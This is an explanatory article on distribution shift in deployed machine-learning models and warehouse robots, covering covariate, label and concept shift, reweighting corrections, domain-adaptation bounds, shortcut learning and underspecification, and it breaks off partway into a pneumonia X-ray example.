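# Adapting learned models to new customers, products and sensors: why distribution shift is hard for deployed AI and robots

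## What changes when a trained model is moved to a new site

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. To build one that recognises parcels, developers collect many parcel photographs, label each with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers mostly match the labels. The model then tends to work on parcels like those in the photographs. It may not work on other parcels, with another camera, or in a building where the staff sort by different rules, and this uncertainty returns with every new customer. The difficulty is called distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. The conditions that produced the training data are called the source, and the new conditions in which the model must work are called the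 target.

### Training, testing and deployment

Each training example pairs an input $x$, such as an image, with a label $y$, the right answer for that input. A loss function $l$ scores how bad the model's answer $f(x)$ is, and training searches for the model with the lowest average loss over the $n$ examples from the source $s$:

$$\hat{R}_s(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

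The average loss on the training data is an estimate of the expected loss over everything the source might produce, which nobody can measure directly. To check this estimate, developers hold back part of the data, never train on it, and compute the average error there. This held-out test can reveal that a model has only memorised its training examples. It predicts performance in deployment (the model's working life after testing) only if the deployment data come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of cases, in the same proportions, with the same right answers. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the source and target distributions differ, training has minimised the average loss on the source but has not optimised the model for the target.

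A model's average error can change at a new site even if its error rate on each type of item stays the same. Suppose a model mishandles 2% of boxes and 15% of soft bags. Its average error is 3.3% at a site where 90% of parcels are boxes and the rest are bags, but 9.8% at a site where only 40% are boxes.

Amazon's Robin robots, which work at industrial scale, use suction cups to lift packages off a conveyor belt and set them one at a time on mobile carriers. In *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict whether a proposed pick would succeed, using the recorded outcomes of past picks as labels. Their main training set held about 335,000 successes and 60,000 failures, with failures deliberately over-represented. In one held-out set, 94.4% of picks had succeeded, so a model that always predicted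 success would have been right 94.4% of the time but useless for choosing between picks. They therefore scored models by the probability of ranking a random successful pick above a random failed one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The robots in the training data had mostly gripped packages near the centre. Replacing about 41,000 of these centred picks, roughly a tenth of the training set, with picks spread more widely over the package raised the score on held-out picks from anywhere on the package from 0.802 to 0.848. The score on held-out centred picks hardly changed (0.755 to 0.758), so a developer who ran only that test would have seen almost no benefit from the added variety.

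Li and colleagues also report that more recent training data helped, though the evidence for this is weaker. On the centred test, a model trained on older picks scored 0.725 against 0.755 for the newer one, but the older training set was also much smaller. On the other test, the older model scored about the same as the newer centred model (0.807 against 0.802).

Researchers have studied the mismatch between training and use under several names. Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed one form, covariate shift, in 2000. In 2006 Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues ran a workshop at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, called *Learning when test and training inputs have different distributions*, and followed it with a book, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). Language-processing researchers used the term "domain adaptation", which *Cross-Lingual Adaptation using Structural Correspondence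 Learning* (2010) describes as the same underlying problem from another community's viewpoint. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists robustness to distributional shift as one of five practical research problems about accidents. Its example is a cleaning robot whose office habits might be dangerous on a factory floor. The paper describes the assumption that training and test distributions match as an "extremely brittle implicit contract" that is hard to check and rarely true.

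### From warehouse A to warehouse B

One example is a parcel-sorting robot trained in warehouse A, where most parcels are cardboard boxes. A camera points straight down at the belt, and the arm lifts each parcel by suction and puts it into a chute according to its postcode. The operator then installs the same robot in warehouse B, which handles far more soft plastic bags and has a different make of camera, mounted at an angle. Warehouse B also sends anything marked fragile to a staffed bench, whatever the postcode.

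The warehouses are fictional, but real ones vary in similar ways. Li and colleagues list rigid boxes, deformable bags and semi-rigid containers among the packages Robin handles. The workcells, each a robot with its belt and fixtures, differ in layout, the surfaces the arm picks from, the model of arm and the tool on the end of it.

The bags are new products with different physical properties, which matter because a suction cup needs a seal. In the Robin data, one of the significant predictors of a successful pick was how closely a flat plane fitted the package's surface. The engineers suspect this is because flatter surfaces seal better. A half-empty bag wrinkles and sags, and its contents may have slid to one end, which a camera above the belt can't detect.

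The new camera changes the robot's sensory inputs but not the parcels. A box that used to appear as an upright brown rectangle is now a skewed shape in a slightly different colour. Amos Storkey begins his chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* with the example of a company that has developed recognition software for its own cameras and wants to sell it for use on others. For a robot, geometry matters as well as appearance, because an error in the assumed position of the camera causes an error in where the suction cups land.

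A new customer with its own workflow can have a different routing rule, which makes the model's old answer wrong even when the parcel and the picture are both familiar. The robot can't learn the new rule from pictures of parcels, however many it collects, so somebody has to state it or show it. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) lists this kind of local knowledge among the obstacles to useful robots, with examples such as where the supplies are kept and how a person likes their meals cooked. The essay is an argument without measurements, but the point holds even for the simplest sorting job.

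It helps to distinguish these differences because they need very different repairs. A technician may be able to fix much of the camera problem by recalibrating, while the bags may call for new training data and the fragile rule might need one line in a settings file. In practice, all these changes arrive on the same day, and a parcel in the wrong chute could be the fault of the camera or of the rule. Detailed failure records help narrow down the cause. The Robin team separates failures into planning failures, where the robot finds no feasible pick, holding failures, where it drops the package, and multi-pick failures, where it picks up two packages together. A run of holding failures at warehouse B would suggest a problem with the bags and would not be evidence against the routing software.

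### What a robot policy is

A policy is the learned function that maps what a robot senses to its actions. Some policies output one action at each step, and others output a short sequence of actions. A robot can also divide this work among several components. In Robin, a neural network outlines the packages in the image and tags their material, a much smaller model scores the candidate picks, and conventional software rejects any pick that would cause a collision. Li and colleagues preferred this arrangement to a model that goes straight from pixels to a prediction, partly because they found it hard to work out why the pixel-based version failed on a given pick. Separate stages help when the robot moves to a new site because an engineer can check them one by one.

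Many recent systems start from a pretrained model, which has been trained on a large, broad dataset without a particular job in mind. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. A pretrained vision-language model, for example, has learned from an internet-scale collection of images paired with text, and can recognise objects and interpret instructions without any robot data.

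A vision-language-action model is a policy built on a vision-language model, with robot actions as its output. *Look Before Acting* (2026) divides the typical design into three components. A visual encoder turns the camera image into numbers, a language model combines them with an instruction such as "put the grey bag in chute four", and an action decoder converts the result into movement. Developers train the whole model on demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the task done correctly, usually by a person steering the robot. In the datasets that *LA4VLA* (2026) describes, each recording contains the images, the sequence of actions and a written instruction stating the goal.

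Pretraining on internet images can help the robot at warehouse B recognise plastic mailing bags, which are common online even though warehouse A may have had hardly any. But according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), vision-language models recognise objects but cannot predict contact forces or how a material will deform. So the pretrained part may identify the bag correctly on the first morning, and the arm may still drop it. Knowledge of how a bag behaves under suction has to come from other data, most obviously from robots that have lifted bags.

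### Generalise, adapt or abstain

Ideally, the robot generalises to warehouse B, meaning it works there unchanged. If it picks boxes as reliably at B as at A despite the new camera, it has generalised across cameras, but this doesn't show whether it can pick bags. Researchers call a test zero-shot when the model has had no data from the new site or its objects, although it may have learned the skill elsewhere.

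Failing that, the robot or its engineers can adapt the model by using information from the target to change how it behaves there. Fine-tuning on labelled pictures of bags and typing the fragile rule into the robot's instructions are both adaptation, although the second changes the robot's behaviour without changing the trained model.

The remaining option is for the robot to abstain and hand the parcel to a person or to a safe default, such as a belt that leads to manual sorting. For Amodei and colleagues, reasonable performance under shift means that a model often does well on the new distribution, and that there is some way to detect when it does badly, so that the system can act conservatively or ask for human input. They require detection because speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones, yet often assign high confidence to the wrong transcription. Some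 of the team had seen this in systems they had trained themselves. A sorting robot with the same fault would send parcels down the wrong chutes instead of abstaining.

Abstention also has a downside, because a robot that diverts every soft bag makes no mistakes with bags but automates none of that work. How much caution is sensible depends on the rest of the installation. A misread address causes a small delay if a barcode scan after the pick catches it, but sends the parcel to the wrong city if nothing downstream does. This is one reason why *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues that roboticists should reason about the competence of the whole system and not about its learned components in isolation.

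### What "quickly" is measured in

A claim that a model adapts quickly may mean that it needs few labelled examples, few hours of demonstrations, little engineer time or little downtime, and there is no fixed way to convert between these measures.

Some labelled examples take much more work to collect than others. A worker can read out a destination in seconds. If a robot's own sensors record whether a pick succeeded, that label takes no human time. But the informative cases are the failures, and a person or machine has to correct each one. At a success rate of 94%, a site needs nearly 17,000 picks to collect 1,000 failures.

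Demonstrations take an operator's time. If each one lasts a minute and putting the parcels back takes another, 200 of them take nearly seven hours. Engineers also spend time on calibration, retraining and finding out what went wrong, and this can far outweigh the rest. A method that needs ten demonstrations and a week of tuning may well cost more than one that needs 200 demonstrations and no tuning. Downtime is the period when the line stops or people sort by hand. A robot that keeps working while it adapts avoids the stoppage, but it practices on the customer's parcels. These measures exclude the cost of pretraining, which the developer pays before the robot arrives and can spread over many sites.

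At high volume, even a small drop in reliability causes many failed picks. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Robin fleet handles up to 6 million packages a day, so a drop of one percentage point in the success rate would mean up to 60,000 more failed picks daily. In a comparison of about 180,000 picks, the learned pick-scoring model succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 95.0% for hand-written rules. If moving to a new site lowered the model's success rate by two points, the loss would more than cancel that gain.

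Losses of that size are also hard to detect in a short trial, so testing the adapted robot adds to the work of adapting it. Suppose the installer runs 100 test picks at warehouse B and sees two failures. That suggests a 98% success rate, but a robot that fails on 5% of its picks has about a 12% chance of two or fewer failures in 100. To tell 98% from 95% with any confidence, the installer needs several hundred picks from B's own mix of boxes and bags, and someone has to record the result of each.

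## Three kinds of distribution shift and the correction each allows

An installer can sometimes estimate the robot's error rate at warehouse B from data collected at warehouse A, without running several hundred new test picks. Whether this works depends on which part of the data's probability distribution has stayed the same. Researchers distinguish three kinds of distribution shift on this basis.

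Write $p$ for the source distribution and $q$ for the target. Then $p(x,y)$ is the probability that a parcel at warehouse A produces the picture $x$ and has the right answer $y$. There are two ways to split it into factors:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

In the first, $p(x)$ is how often each picture occurs, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each answer given the picture. In the second, $p(y)$ is how common each answer is, and $p(x \mid y)$ describes what parcels with that answer look like.

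Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs (which statisticians call covariates) changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, so $q(x) \neq p(x)$ but $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. Warehouse B's extra bags are an example, as long as a bag with a given address still belongs in the same chute. Under label shift, $q(y) \neq p(y)$ but $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$, as would happen if more of B's parcels arrived damaged but damage looked the same as before. Under concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, so $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$, as with B's rule about fragile parcels. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists "conditional shift" and "concept drift" as other names for concept shift.

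Label shift usually changes $p(y \mid x)$ too, so it is sometimes confused with concept shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor that sees only whether a patient has a cough. During an epidemic, the disease produces the same symptoms, but a cough is much stronger evidence of pneumonia because pneumonia is more common. This is label shift, not concept shift, because the meaning of "pneumonia" hasn't changed. If the input fully determines the label, $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, and covariate shift and label shift can both hold at once.

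The direction of causation is a rough guide to choosing between the two assumptions. Lipton and colleagues, following Schölkopf and others, associate covariate shift with problems where the input causes the answer, and label shift with problems where the answer causes the input. A printed postcode determines the chute, so covariate shift is the natural assumption for routing. Damage makes a parcel look crushed, so label shift suits a damage detector.

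### Covariate shift: reweighting the old data

The expected loss of a model $f$ at the target is an average over the target's pictures and answers:

$$R_q(f) = \sum_{x,y} q(x)\,q(y \mid x)\,l\big(f(x),y\big)$$

Covariate shift allows us to replace $q(y \mid x)$ with $p(y \mid x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ then turns the sum into an average over the source:

$$R_q(f) = \sum_{x,y} \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,l\big(f(x),y\big) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[w(x)\,l(f(x),y)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

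So we can estimate the error at B from labelled examples from A by weighting each example by how often its input occurs at B relative to A. This is importance weighting, which *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits to Shimodaira's 2000 paper. The same weights can be used in the training loss, so that errors count more on inputs that are more common at B than at A.

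Suppose warehouse A handles 90% boxes and 10% bags, and the model gets 2% of boxes and 20% of bags wrong. Its average error at A is $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%$. Warehouse B handles 30% boxes and 70% bags. Each box from A gets a weight of $0.3/0.9 = 1/3$ and each bag a weight of $0.7/0.1 = 7$, so the weighted error is

$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 7 \times 20\% = 14.6\%$$

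This equals the average that B's own mix would give. The installer had to know the proportions of boxes and bags at B, and to be right that the error on each type would stay the same, but did not need to label any parcels there.

The estimate is less precise than the number of examples suggests. Among 1,000 parcels from A, about 100 are bags, and they carry 70% of the total weight. The effective sample size is a rule of thumb for this loss:

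$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(900 \times \frac{1}{3} + 100 \times 7)^2}{900 \times \frac{1}{9} + 100 \times 49} = \frac{1000^2}{5000} = 200$$

The 1,000 parcels from A estimate the error at B about as precisely as 200 parcels from B would. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) expresses the same quantity as a share of the sample, here 20%, and describes it as a heuristic. The heuristic doesn't account for where the errors fall. In this example most of them fall on the heavily weighted bags, and an exact variance calculation for the plain weighted average gives a figure closer to 130.

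With real images, the weights are also unknown, because nobody can count how often an exact picture occurs. Developers therefore estimate them indirectly. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes a standard procedure. Developers pool equal numbers of unlabelled pictures from the two sites and train a classifier to tell which site each came from. If the classifier gives a picture the probability $c$ of coming from B, its weight is the odds $c/(1-c)$. In the example, the pool would contain 700 bags from B for every 100 from A, so an accurate classifier would give a bag a probability of 0.875, which makes its weight 7.

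This procedure becomes unreliable when the camera changes as well. If B's pictures have a different angle and background, the classifier can identify the site almost perfectly from those alone. Nearly all of A's pictures then get weights close to zero, and the estimate depends on the few that resemble B's. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that, in the limit of large samples, adding input features never raises the effective sample size and may lower it. They recommend reducing the number of features before weighting. An installer could, for example, weight by package type alone, but this is correct only if the error rate within each type is the same under both cameras.

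Another remedy, proposed by Shimodaira, is to soften the weights by raising each one to a power between 0 and 1, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024). With a power of one half, the weights in the example become about 0.58 and 2.65. The effective sample size rises from 200 to about 615, which makes the estimate steadier, but the weighted error, after dividing by the total weight, is 8.1% when the true error is 14.6%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that the best power depends on things the developer doesn't know, such as the noise level and how accurately the ratio has been estimated, so no setting suits every site.

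### Label shift: working backwards from the model's mistakes

Suppose the robot also has a damage detector. On labelled parcels at A, it flags 90% of damaged parcels (its hit rate) and 5% of intact ones (its false-alarm rate). At B it flags 22% of parcels, and nobody has checked which flags are right. If $\pi$ is the unknown share of damaged parcels at B, then

$$0.90\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi) = 0.22, \qquad \pi = \frac{0.22 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.20$$

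So 20% of B's parcels are damaged. Label shift justifies using A's hit rate and false-alarm rate at B in this calculation. The detector's output depends only on the picture, so if damaged parcels look the same at both sites, it flags the same fraction of them.

For any number of classes, the method uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer to items of each true class. Here it is

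$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.22 \\ 0.78 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.05 \\ 0.10 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} q(\text{damaged}) \\ q(\text{intact}) \end{pmatrix}$$

The left side is how often the model gives each answer at B, and inverting the matrix recovers the true share of each class. Lipton and colleagues call this black-box shift estimation, because it requires only the model's outputs and works even if the model is biased or badly calibrated (its stated probabilities don't match how often it is right). Besides label shift itself, the method requires that the training data include every class that occurs at the target and that the matrix be invertible. If a detector flagged damaged and intact parcels equally often, the matrix would not be invertible, since the flags would carry no information about damage.

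An engineer who knows the new frequencies can retrain with weights $q(y)/p(y)$ or simply adjust how the system responds to a flag. If 5% of A's parcels were damaged, a flag at A meant a 49% chance of damage, whereas the same flag at B means an 82% chance. A system that diverts parcels when damage is more likely than not should therefore ignore flags at A and act on them at B, even though the detector hasn't changed.

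Small samples make these estimates uncertain. If the 22% flag rate comes from only 100 parcels, the standard error of the damage estimate is about five percentage points, before allowing for any error in the hit rate and false-alarm rate. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) reports a test that ignored this kind of uncertainty, using 100 labelled source examples and 100 unlabelled target ones. Sets of answers designed to contain the right one 90% of the time did so clearly less often, even though the weight estimates were unbiased. The paper's own method puts a confidence interval around each measured rate and keeps every set of weights consistent with all the intervals. If the hit rate could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, the false-alarm rate from 3% to 7%, and the flag rate from 18% to 26%, the damaged share could be anywhere from 12.5% to 28%. On images from a driving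 dataset, the method gave narrower ranges than an earlier one that inverted the matrix with intervals in place of numbers.

The other main approach is maximum likelihood, which starts with the source frequencies, uses them to adjust the model's probabilities for each target item, averages the adjusted probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies stop changing. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), this consistently beats confusion-matrix methods in experiments if the developer first calibrates the model. Confusion-matrix methods don't need calibration, so they are safer for a model whose probabilities nobody has checked.

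Neither method is reliable if the label-shift assumption is false, however much data it uses. Suppose glare from B's camera raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%. The detector still flags 22% of parcels, but the true damaged share is now $(0.22-0.15)/(0.90-0.15)$, or about 9%. An installer who assumes label shift would estimate 20%. More unlabelled parcels would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 9%. Checking a few dozen flagged parcels by hand would expose the mistake, because only about 38% of the flags would be correct, compared with the 82% expected under label shift.

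### Concept shift: the same picture needs a new answer

Suppose the customer at B decides to send small padded envelopes to a customs desk. Warehouse A sorted them by postcode, like all other parcels. If these envelopes make up 8% of parcels at both sites and the model used to sort them all correctly, its error rate at B rises by eight percentage points.

Neither correction helps with this. The pictures occur as often as before, so every importance weight is 1 and the weighted error is the same as the old one. The model's answers are also in the same proportions as before, so the confusion-matrix method finds no change in frequencies. Somebody has to tell the robot about the change, as with the fragile rule.

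The amount of new information needed depends on the change. In an extreme example, Dive into Deep Learning describes a task that switches from distinguishing cats from dogs to distinguishing white animals from black ones. Collecting new labels and training from scratch may then be the best option. Such cases are rare, and for gradual changes the book recommends continuing to train the existing model on recent data. The customs rule is even easier to handle, because an engineer can write it down as long as the robot already recognises padded envelopes.

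Whether a shift counts as concept shift also depends on the model's input. If the input includes the site's name or a written sorting rule along with the picture, a padded envelope at site A and one at site B are different inputs and can have different correct answers. One model can then be correct at both sites, though it still has to learn how to use the extra input.

### Inputs the source never produced

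The support of a distribution is, informally, the set of inputs that can occur under it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) formally defines it as the set of points for which every surrounding region, however small, has positive probability. Importance weighting requires the target's support to lie inside the source's. Otherwise, some inputs have $q(x) > 0$ and $p(x) = 0$, so their weight $q(x)/p(x)$ would be infinite.

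Inputs that occur in the target data but never in the source data would need an infinite weight, but the calculation doesn't reveal this. The source data contain no examples of them to weight, so the weighted average leaves them out. Suppose 10% of B's parcels are cardboard tubes, which A never handled, and the error on the other 90% is 14.6%. The overall error at B is between 13.1%, if the robot handles every tube correctly, and 23.1%, if it fails on all of them, and A's data can't narrow this range.

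Covariate shift may still hold, since a tube addressed to a given postcode belongs in the same chute at either warehouse, but A's data provide no evidence that it does. Chen and Xia point out that outside the source's support, the source's $p(y \mid x)$ can take any value without contradicting the source distribution, so comparing it with $q(y \mid x)$ there has no definite meaning. Their own measure of concept shift pairs each target input with nearby source inputs and compares their answers. It is well defined for tubes, which it would pair with the most similar boxes, but calculating it requires labels from both sites.

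Saying anything about the tubes requires further assumptions. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) uses an example to illustrate that adaptation is impossible without overlap between source and target or some other assumption. A common assumption is that similar inputs have similar answers. This is plausible for reading the address on a tube, but much less so for lifting the tube with a suction cup designed for flat surfaces.

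Even a partial lack of overlap can make the standard corrections fail. The textbook describes a startup, advised by its authors, that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet without detecting the disease. The authors thought conventional methods were unlikely to correct such an extreme shift, and the money spent on the samples was wasted.

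### Changes that fit more than one definition

A new camera is the hardest case to classify. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats changes in brightness and contrast as covariate shift, which is reasonable because a darker picture of a parcel still shows the same parcel. But *Dive into Deep Learning* lists the slow wear of traffic-camera lenses under the heading of concept shift, as an example of gradual change. Both can be right, depending on how the lens changes the picture. If it only darkens the picture, the correct answers stay the same, though very dark pictures may fall outside the source's support. If it blurs the picture until a "fragile" sticker looks like a smudge, a smudge that used to mean dirt may now mean fragile, and $p(y \mid x)$ has changed.

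Moving a robot arm's camera can cause concept shift. Suppose $y$ is the point in the workcell where the suction cup should land. If someone moves the camera five centimetres to the left, a picture identical to an old one now corresponds to a parcel five centimetres further left, so the correct $y$ for that picture changes by the same amount. Recalibration corrects this exactly, with no new training data, so concept shift can be easy to repair when its form is known.

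The kind of shift a new type of item causes depends on what $y$ stands for, so it can differ between two models in the same robot. In the 2025 survey on autonomous systems, adding a new class is an example of label shift. If the model's job is to name the packaging, the tubes are such a class, but the confusion-matrix method can't handle them because it requires every class to appear in the training data. If the job is to choose a chute by postcode, the tubes are new inputs with existing labels, which makes them a case of covariate shift with a support mismatch.

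Seasonal changes often combine several kinds of shift. In December, warehouse B might receive more gift boxes (covariate shift) and more parcels crushed in overfull vans (label shift for the damage detector), and the customer might introduce a temporary rule for express deliveries (concept shift). The textbook mentions a recommendation system that works through the winter and then keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas. If the system's input includes the shopper but not the date, this is concept shift, because the right answer for the same input has changed. Adding the date to the input removes the concept shift, but if the system was trained only in winter, July inputs would then fall outside the support of its training data.

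### A bound on the error at a new site

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how bad a model's error at the target could be without assuming that the shift was of any particular kind. Their result covers questions with two answers, such as whether a parcel goes to the staffed bench. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of models that the training procedure can choose from. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $f$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

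$$R_q(f) \;\le\; R_p(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{d}_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2D\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda$$

The first term, $R_p(f)$, is the model's error at the source, which a held-out test can estimate.

The second term measures how much the inputs at A and B differ in ways that affect how often models in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. Two models may disagree at different rates at A and B. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of models in $\mathcal{H}$, and the hat marks an estimate from samples. Estimating it requires no labels, because we can check whether two models agree without knowing which is right. Developers usually approximate it by training a classifier to tell A's inputs from B's. The better the classifier does, the larger the estimate.

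The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from only $m$ unlabelled inputs per site. It grows with the VC dimension $D$, which measures how flexible the set of models is, and shrinks as $m$ increases.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of errors at A and B that any single model in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. It enters the bound because the proof compares $f$ with the model that achieves this minimum, $f^*$, in three steps. The error of $f$ at B is at most the error of $f^*$ at B plus the rate at which the two models disagree there. Their disagreement at B exceeds their disagreement at A by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement at A is at most the sum of their errors there, since two models that are both right about a parcel can't disagree. Together, these steps bound the error of $f$ at B by its error at A, plus half the divergence, plus the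 two errors of $f^*$, which sum to $\lambda$.

Measuring $\lambda$ requires the error of $f^*$ at B, and therefore labels from B. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough target labels to measure it accurately would not need to adapt a source model. In their experiments, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, they assumed $\lambda$ was negligible because words of praise mean much the same for books as for clothing. The bound could not confirm this judgement about language.

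The customs rule shows why that judgement matters. The inputs at A and B are the same, so the divergence is zero. But a model that sees only the picture must get each padded envelope wrong at one site or the other. These envelopes make up 8% of parcels, so $\lambda$ is at least 8%. All of the added error is in $\lambda$, the one term that unlabelled data can't measure.

Reducing the second term, the divergence, can increase the last term, $\lambda$. Many adaptation methods transform the inputs so that source and target look alike, and *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this fails. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those in the upper half are positive. The target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those in the lower half are positive. A model that answers "positive" between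 −0.5 and 1.5 is always right at both sites, so $\lambda$ is 0. Shifting both sets of inputs onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes them match perfectly and reduces the divergence to 0, but each point is then positive at one site and negative at the other. Every model's two error rates now add up to 1, so $\lambda$ rises to 1, and a model that is perfect at the source is always wrong at the target.

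A change in label frequencies causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose 5% of parcels are damaged at A and 20% at B, and a transformation makes the two sets of pictures statistically identical. A detector that is perfect at A flags 5% of parcels there, so it also flags 5% at B and misses at least three quarters of the damaged ones. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general lower bound on this kind of error and calls methods that match the inputs while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ.

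The bound is also far too loose to certify a robot. In the review experiments, $D$ was 1,601 and there were at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. With 5,000 reviews, the square-root term alone is about 9.7, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Ben-David and his co-authors said they had too little data for meaningful numbers, so they used the theory to predict patterns instead. As predicted, more distant product types gave higher error on clothing reviews. For values close to those in the experiments, the theory also predicted that a developer with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples would do better to ignore the source data, however much of it there was.

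## Why a model can pass its tests and fail at the next site

A held-out test at warehouse A measures how often the sorter is right there, but not which part of the picture its answers depend on. Suppose parcels at A arrive on a blue belt from a northern depot and a grey belt from a southern one, and the robot must choose between a north chute and a south chute. The model could learn to read the printed address, or it could learn that parcels on the blue belt go north. Belt colour is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer at the source site but not elsewhere. Researchers call reliance on such cues shortcut learning.

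### A shortcut that improves the score at home

Suppose half of warehouse A's parcels go north, the belt colour matches the right chute for 95% of parcels, and 10% of addresses are too smudged to read. A model that reads addresses and guesses the smudged ones is right 95% of the time. A model that reads addresses where it can and otherwise goes by the belt is right 99.5% of the time, so training at A favours the second model. If warehouse B uses blue for the south, with the same 95% match, the second model gets only 5% of the smudged parcels right. Its accuracy falls to 90.5%, while the model that ignores the belt stays at 95%.

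The installer cannot detect this with any held-out test from A, because the test pictures show the same belts as the training pictures. For the smudged parcels, the change at B is a concept shift.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure and cite a medical example. A model for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The marks reflect the surgeon's judgement, which may rest on information that isn't in the photograph, so the most accurate model on the training data has to use them. But a clinic would want the model's opinion before a surgeon has marked the lesion.

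### Models that tie at home and differ elsewhere

Now suppose every address at A is legible and the belt colour always matches the chute. A model that reads addresses and a model that reads belt colour both score 100% on the training data and on any held-out test from A. If B has a single grey belt, the address reader still scores 100%, but the belt reader sends everything south and scores 50%. The data from A gives no reason to prefer either model, because pictures of northern parcels on a grey belt lie outside the source's support, meaning A never produces them.

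This is an example of underspecification, in which a training procedure could return many different models with equally good held-out scores. Which one it returns depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights and other chance elements of training. Hiding the belt from the model would remedy the problem without lowering accuracy at A, whereas it would lower the smudged-address model's accuracy there by 4.5 points.

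D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people $I$ changes as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

Here $S$ is the number of people still susceptible, $N$ the population, $\beta$ the transmission rate and $D$ the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Case counts from those weeks determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. In an outbreak that starts from a few cases, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% with the first pair and below 5% with the second.

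The same thing happens in large neural networks. The team trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on corrupted ones.

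Their test on eye scans is closer to the move to warehouse B, because it involves a new camera. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the seed, and tested them on a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, by more than sampling noise would easily explain, although only 287 images came from that camera. In a detailed comparison of two copies, their predicted probabilities were about equally trustworthy on the four familiar cameras but differed markedly in trustworthiness on the new one.

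For an installer, this means a successful trial at B is evidence about the trained copy that was tested. If the supplier retrains the sorter on the same data with the same code, the new copy may score the same at A but behave differently at B, so it needs its own trial.

### The pneumonia classifier that could recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays and tested them on images from other hospitals. The 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

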